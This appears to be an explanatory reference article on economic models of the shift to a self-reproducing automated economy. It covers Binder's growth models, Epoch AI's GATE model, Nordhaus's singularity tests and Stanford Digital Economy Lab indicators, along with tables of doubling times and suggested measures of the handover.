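An automated economy would probably begin as a few factories inside today's economy, and somebody outside would have to pay for the first machines. The change from one loop to the other happens as those factories come to produce most of what they need to expand. In simple models this takes a year or two, but several more years pass before total output doubles.

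### When an automated sector outgrows its funding

Binder has modeled the path from today's economy to an automated one. In the simplest version, investors put a share i of today's yearly output Y into a sector where machines do all the work. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K also grows by itself at the self-reproduction rate g:

dK/dt = gK + iY

Y stays constant in the model. If the sector starts with no capital, the solution is

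K(t) = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

The term gK is growth that the sector provides for itself, and iY is growth that outsiders pay for. The two are equal when e^(gt) reaches 2, which happens after

t = ln 2/g

At a g of 0.6 a year, close to Binder's rate for the US economy with present working hours, this takes about 14 months. The date doesn't depend on how much outsiders invest, because doubling their investment also doubles the sector's capital, and so doubles how much the sector can reinvest.

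Total output doubles only when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output requires k units of capital, this takes

t = ln(1 + gk/i)/g

The table sets k at 3, roughly the US ratio.

| Share of output that outsiders invest | Self-financed growth overtakes outside money | Automated sector's output at that point, relative to the old economy | Total output doubles |
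|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.2 years | 7% | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 1.2 years | 0.6% | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | 1.2 years | 0.06% | 12.5 years |

Binder's own figures are about five years for 13% and about twelve years for 0.1%. The United States invests about 13% of its output in physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing, so the top row would require all of that investment.

Binder's outsiders are investors in general. Reading iY as the money that the revenue loop brings in is this reference's own interpretation. The fit is imperfect because developers now spend that money on chips and data centers that people still have to build. Until machines can do that work, the spending doesn't create a sector that can grow by itself.

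The revenue loop's money is growing fast, while iY is constant. If outside money grows at a rate h, self-financed growth overtakes it only if h is less than twice g. With g at 0.6, this takes 22 months if outside money doubles every year and a little over three and a half years if it triples. If outside money quadruples every year, it stays ahead for as long as the quadrupling lasts. Fast growth in the revenue loop could therefore delay the change from one loop to the other, even though it would make the automated sector larger.

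### From an investment boom to a larger economy

The simple model treats all capital as interchangeable, as if a homebuilder could start making machine tools tomorrow. Binder's fuller model follows 71 US industries, each limited by its own equipment and by what the others can supply. A planner decides what to build while keeping consumption at today's level. The best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end, whether that product is electricity or shoes.

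Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy takes longest, since it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Because every industry uses energy, energy output is a reasonable measure of the economy's size. With present working hours, it doubles after 4.3 years, again after another 1.9 years, and a third time 1.5 years later.

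Running all equipment around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays and consumption lengthen it again. Each cell in the next table gives the time until energy output doubles, followed by the time until it quadruples.

| Most that the economy can invest | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 / 3.8 years | 4.1 / 6.0 years | 5.6 / 7.8 years |
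| 50% of output | 2.6 / 4.5 years | 4.3 / 6.6 years | 5.8 / 8.4 years |
| 30% of output | 3.8 / 6.6 years | 5.3 / 8.5 years | 6.7 / more than 10 years |

A one-year delay loses more time than limiting investment to 30% of output does. Investing more than about 70% saves no more time, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, since people are using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

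*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses a single industry to explain why delays slow growth. If output takes T years to become working capital, today's additions come from the smaller capital stock of T years ago. The growth rate r then satisfies

r = ge^(−rT)

With g at 0.6, a six-month delay lowers growth to 0.47 and a one-year delay lowers it to 0.40. In the simple model of outside funding, the six-month delay would move the handover from 14 months to about 23, and the one-year delay would move it to about 31.

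At first, this process would resemble an ordinary investment boom. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Rising prices and busy construction workers would therefore be poor evidence that the economy-wide loop had not begun.

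These times all start from the day machines can do every job. The economy would probably have moved partway toward the new mix of industries by then, which would shorten the transition. But the first automated building projects would be slower than later ones, and investors might hesitate before moving their money.

### A model of the years before full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the earlier period, when AI can do only some tasks. In the model, investment pays for chips, data centers and research, which increase effective compute. Developers use some of this compute to train models that can do a larger share of human tasks, and the rest to run those models as "digital workers". These work alongside people and ordinary capital to produce output, which a planner divides between consumption and further investment.

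With the model's standard settings, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, and AI can do most tasks within two decades. The planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, because full automation is valuable enough to justify spending that much to reach it sooner. Goldman Sachs estimates that actual AI investment this year is less than 1% of world output.

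Epoch AI reassessed the model three months after releasing it. Growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and pass 30% a year at somewhere between 50% and 70%. The standard settings also produced growth of 23% in 2027, which the researchers considered extremely unlikely. They then added three obstacles:

- Developers receive only part of the value of their research.
- Investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate.
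- Workers whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other tasks.

With all three obstacles, the economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation. The first two obstacles reduced initial AI investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output. The researchers could not fully explain why real investors spend so much less. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or high robot costs, or might see something the model gets wrong. They also warned against being highly confident that explosive growth would or wouldn't happen.

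Epoch AI published two outside reviews that criticize the model on different grounds. Ben Golub, an economist, objects that it treats how well people and AI complement each other as fixed, when AI that now assists experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He also questions whether an economy accumulates AI labor, since operators start and stop copies of an AI model as needed. He thinks algorithms and specialized equipment accumulate instead. This suggests tracking the handover by counting chip factories and power plants rather than AI workers.

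Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, praises how the model turns income from automation into new chip factories. But he thinks its assumptions effectively ignore AI that works faster or better than people, which might build those factories much more quickly. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the outcome he considered most likely.

A more basic problem for dating the handover is that a single planner makes every investment decision in the model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model has no prices, wages or interest rates. The model also has no developers that depend on customers, so it can show growth speeding up as automation spreads but not when outside money stops mattering. It also lets AI do physical work without robots, which makes the economy-wide loop look easier to start than it would be.

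Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, more useful for general patterns than for exact numbers. It also warns that the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. For example, the model values training compute mainly because it lets AI do more tasks, so the planner stops training new AI systems once AI can do every task.

### What to measure

The change would show up late in total output, because the automated sector would still be small when it began to fund most of its own growth. The following measures track that self-funding more directly.

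| Measure | While the revenue loop dominates | Once the economy-wide loop dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Main buyers of AI's output | Households, offices and software firms | Automated factories, mines, builders and power companies |
| Human work needed for each new chip, power plant or building | Enough that faster expansion requires more workers | Almost none |
| Investment as a share of output | About a fifth in the United States | Half or more, if owners reinvest heavily |
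| Capital's share of income | Between a third and two-fifths | Close to 100% |
| Effect of a shrinking workforce | Output grows more slowly | Growth hardly changes |

The investment and capital shares could rise for other reasons. Investors can finance a boom with borrowed money, and a developer with few competitors can earn large profits from ordinary customers. The amount of human work in chips, power and construction is a clearer sign, because an industry that has to hire people in order to expand can't yet reproduce itself.

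The network-adjusted capital share in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) comes close to measuring this. It is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, added up across the whole supply chain.

Suppose a server costs $100. The company that assembles it pays $10 in wages, keeps $20 as the return on its equipment and spends $70 on parts. The companies that supply the parts and materials pay $30 in wages and keep $40. In total, workers receive $40 and owners $60, so the network-adjusted capital share is 60%. At 100%, no stage of production would need paid human work, and the Lab describes this as a full self-replication loop.

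This measure can still rise because of higher profits, without any automation. If the suppliers raised the profit included in their prices from $40 to $80, the server would cost $140 and the capital share would rise to 71%, although every worker was still needed. Even a share of 100% wouldn't guarantee growth, since owners could consume all the output. Measuring hours of human work per chip or per megawatt of new power capacity would avoid the first problem, and measuring the investment share would help with the second.

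### When AI companies fund their own customers

Sales between AI companies can look like an economy buying its own output. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Such deals can pay for real data centers, but the money has to come from outside the deals first.

Suppose a chip company invests $100 of its savings in a developer, which spends the money on the company's chips. The chip company pays $60 of that to its suppliers and workers and invests the remaining $40 in the developer again. The developer buys another $40 of chips, then $16, then $6.40. The purchases add up to about $167, but they shrink each round and stop unless new money arrives from customers or investors.

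In the economy-wide loop, the suppliers are automated too, and they use their income to expand. The economy grows only if its factories make more chips, robots and power plants than it uses up. Passing money around isn't enough, since two firms could trade the same $100 back and forth forever without adding a chip.

AI companies' purchases should therefore not count as evidence of the handover if they depend on money from the companies' suppliers. A robot factory that buys AI services with its own earnings and uses them to build more robot factories would be much better evidence, provided its suppliers could also expand without hiring.

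### Nordhaus's tests and the latest readings

Before the current AI boom, the economist William Nordhaus designed tests for a related change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year. He models an economy that produces with labor and information capital, such as computers and software. The number of workers stays the same, the technology in the capital improves by 10% a year, and capital can replace labor fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25.

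Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, and output becomes proportional to capital multiplied by its technology. Output grows at the technology's rate of improvement plus the saving rate times the output of each unit of capital. Better technology keeps raising the output of each unit, so growth speeds up. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%, and it becomes enormous after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, labor limits output, and progress in information technology eventually stops mattering.

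Nordhaus applied six tests to US data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of them and published new readings in July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous, with an elasticity near 1 | None, because regular estimates are difficult |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | No evidence |
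| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century from 20% growth | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | None, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Positive, but more than a century from 20% growth | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | None yet, for lack of regular data |

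Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending toward products whose prices fell fastest, which would raise overall growth. They were instead shifting it away from those products, but this lowered growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Nordhaus's dates come from extending past trends. Capital's share was about 40% and had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100. An accelerating process wouldn't follow a straight line, so this extrapolation is a poor guide to when such a process would reach 80%. Nordhaus adds that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise.

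The Lab reasonably left out the ratio of capital to output, because in the first section's hypothetical automated economy the ratio stays at 2 however fast the economy grows. If technology improved, each machine would produce more and the ratio would fall.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks twelve indicators, including interest rates and energy use. Six show no evidence of an approaching transformation, four show mild evidence and two show strong evidence. The Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that in May, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The Lab sees no decisive evidence overall.

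Even the two strong readings are weaker evidence than their rating implies, because both continue long upward trends. These are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. The Lab estimates each indicator's trend up to 2019, takes the trend's level in 2010 and simulates how far the indicator would normally stray from that level. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong, so an indicator that has simply kept rising since before the AI boom can qualify.

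The network-adjusted capital share is more relevant to the handover, but it shows no evidence of one. In electronics it is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Owners of capital in the chip supply chain are therefore not yet receiving a growing part of what customers pay.

Electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, which the Lab counts as mild evidence. If energy output doubled in four years, as in Binder's transition, it would grow about 19% a year. Real interest rates are also somewhat high, as one would expect if people thought they would soon be much richer. But heavy borrowing to build data centers could also raise interest rates, even if nobody expected an automated economy.

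Construction still depends on people. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend. The revenue loop should produce this increase, because money from customers and investors pays for builders. The estimate alone doesn't rule out an early transition, since Binder also expects more hiring at first. Evidence for a transition would be stronger if data center construction kept accelerating while the number of builders fell.

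A survey in a Stanford Digital Economy Lab research note may give an earlier warning. Firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia expect to use more AI over the next three years in every application except text generation. The expected increases are relatively large for robotics and autonomous vehicles. If those plans succeed, the first effect should be less human work per unit of output in factories and transport.

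### Would the change be gradual or sudden?

In the simple model of outside funding, the share of growth that the automated sector itself finances is 1 − e^(−gt), which rises smoothly from zero. Using the same values as before, the table shows how much the sector would add to the growth rate of total output.

| Years since the first investment | Self-financed share of the sector's growth | Added growth if outsiders invest 13% of output | Added growth if they invest 0.1% |
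|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 7% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 2 | 70% | 12% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 4 | 91% | 28% a year | 0.4% a year |
| 8 | 99% | 54% a year | 4% a year |
| 12 | over 99% | 59% a year | 26% a year |

With heavy investment, the change from one loop to the other and the rise in economic growth happen together over several years. With very little investment, the automated sector finances nine-tenths of its own growth by the fourth year, but its effect on the whole economy is still too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The later acceleration could seem sudden, even though the sector had been growing steadily for years.

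Weak links or weak feedback could make the change much slower. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, many decades can pass before explosive growth becomes apparent if the feedback is barely strong enough to cause it.

Physical production is more likely to make the transition over several years than all at once. A single industry could change suddenly. If chip factories needed people for only one last step, they could expand only as fast as they could hire for it, and expansion could speed up as soon as machines took over that step. But chip factories also need buildings, electricity, chemicals and precision equipment, and the last human step in each of those industries would probably disappear at a different time. Construction delays would spread the change out further.

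Financial markets could move much faster. The economist Ricardo Caballero models an investment boom driven partly by beliefs that later prove too optimistic. The transition fails if investors correct those beliefs too soon. If they install enough capital first, the economy reaches a lasting state with more capital and higher wages, even though share prices fall.

Whether the economy-wide loop could survive such a correction depends on how much work machines can do by then. In the simple model, if outsiders invest 13% of output for one year and then stop, total output still doubles, a little over a year later than if they had continued. If people still had to build the chips and power plants, the machines already installed could not make up for the lost investment, and expansion would slow as soon as funding did. If outside investors withdrew and automated factories kept adding capacity at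 nearly the same pace, that would be unusually clear evidence that the handover had already happened.
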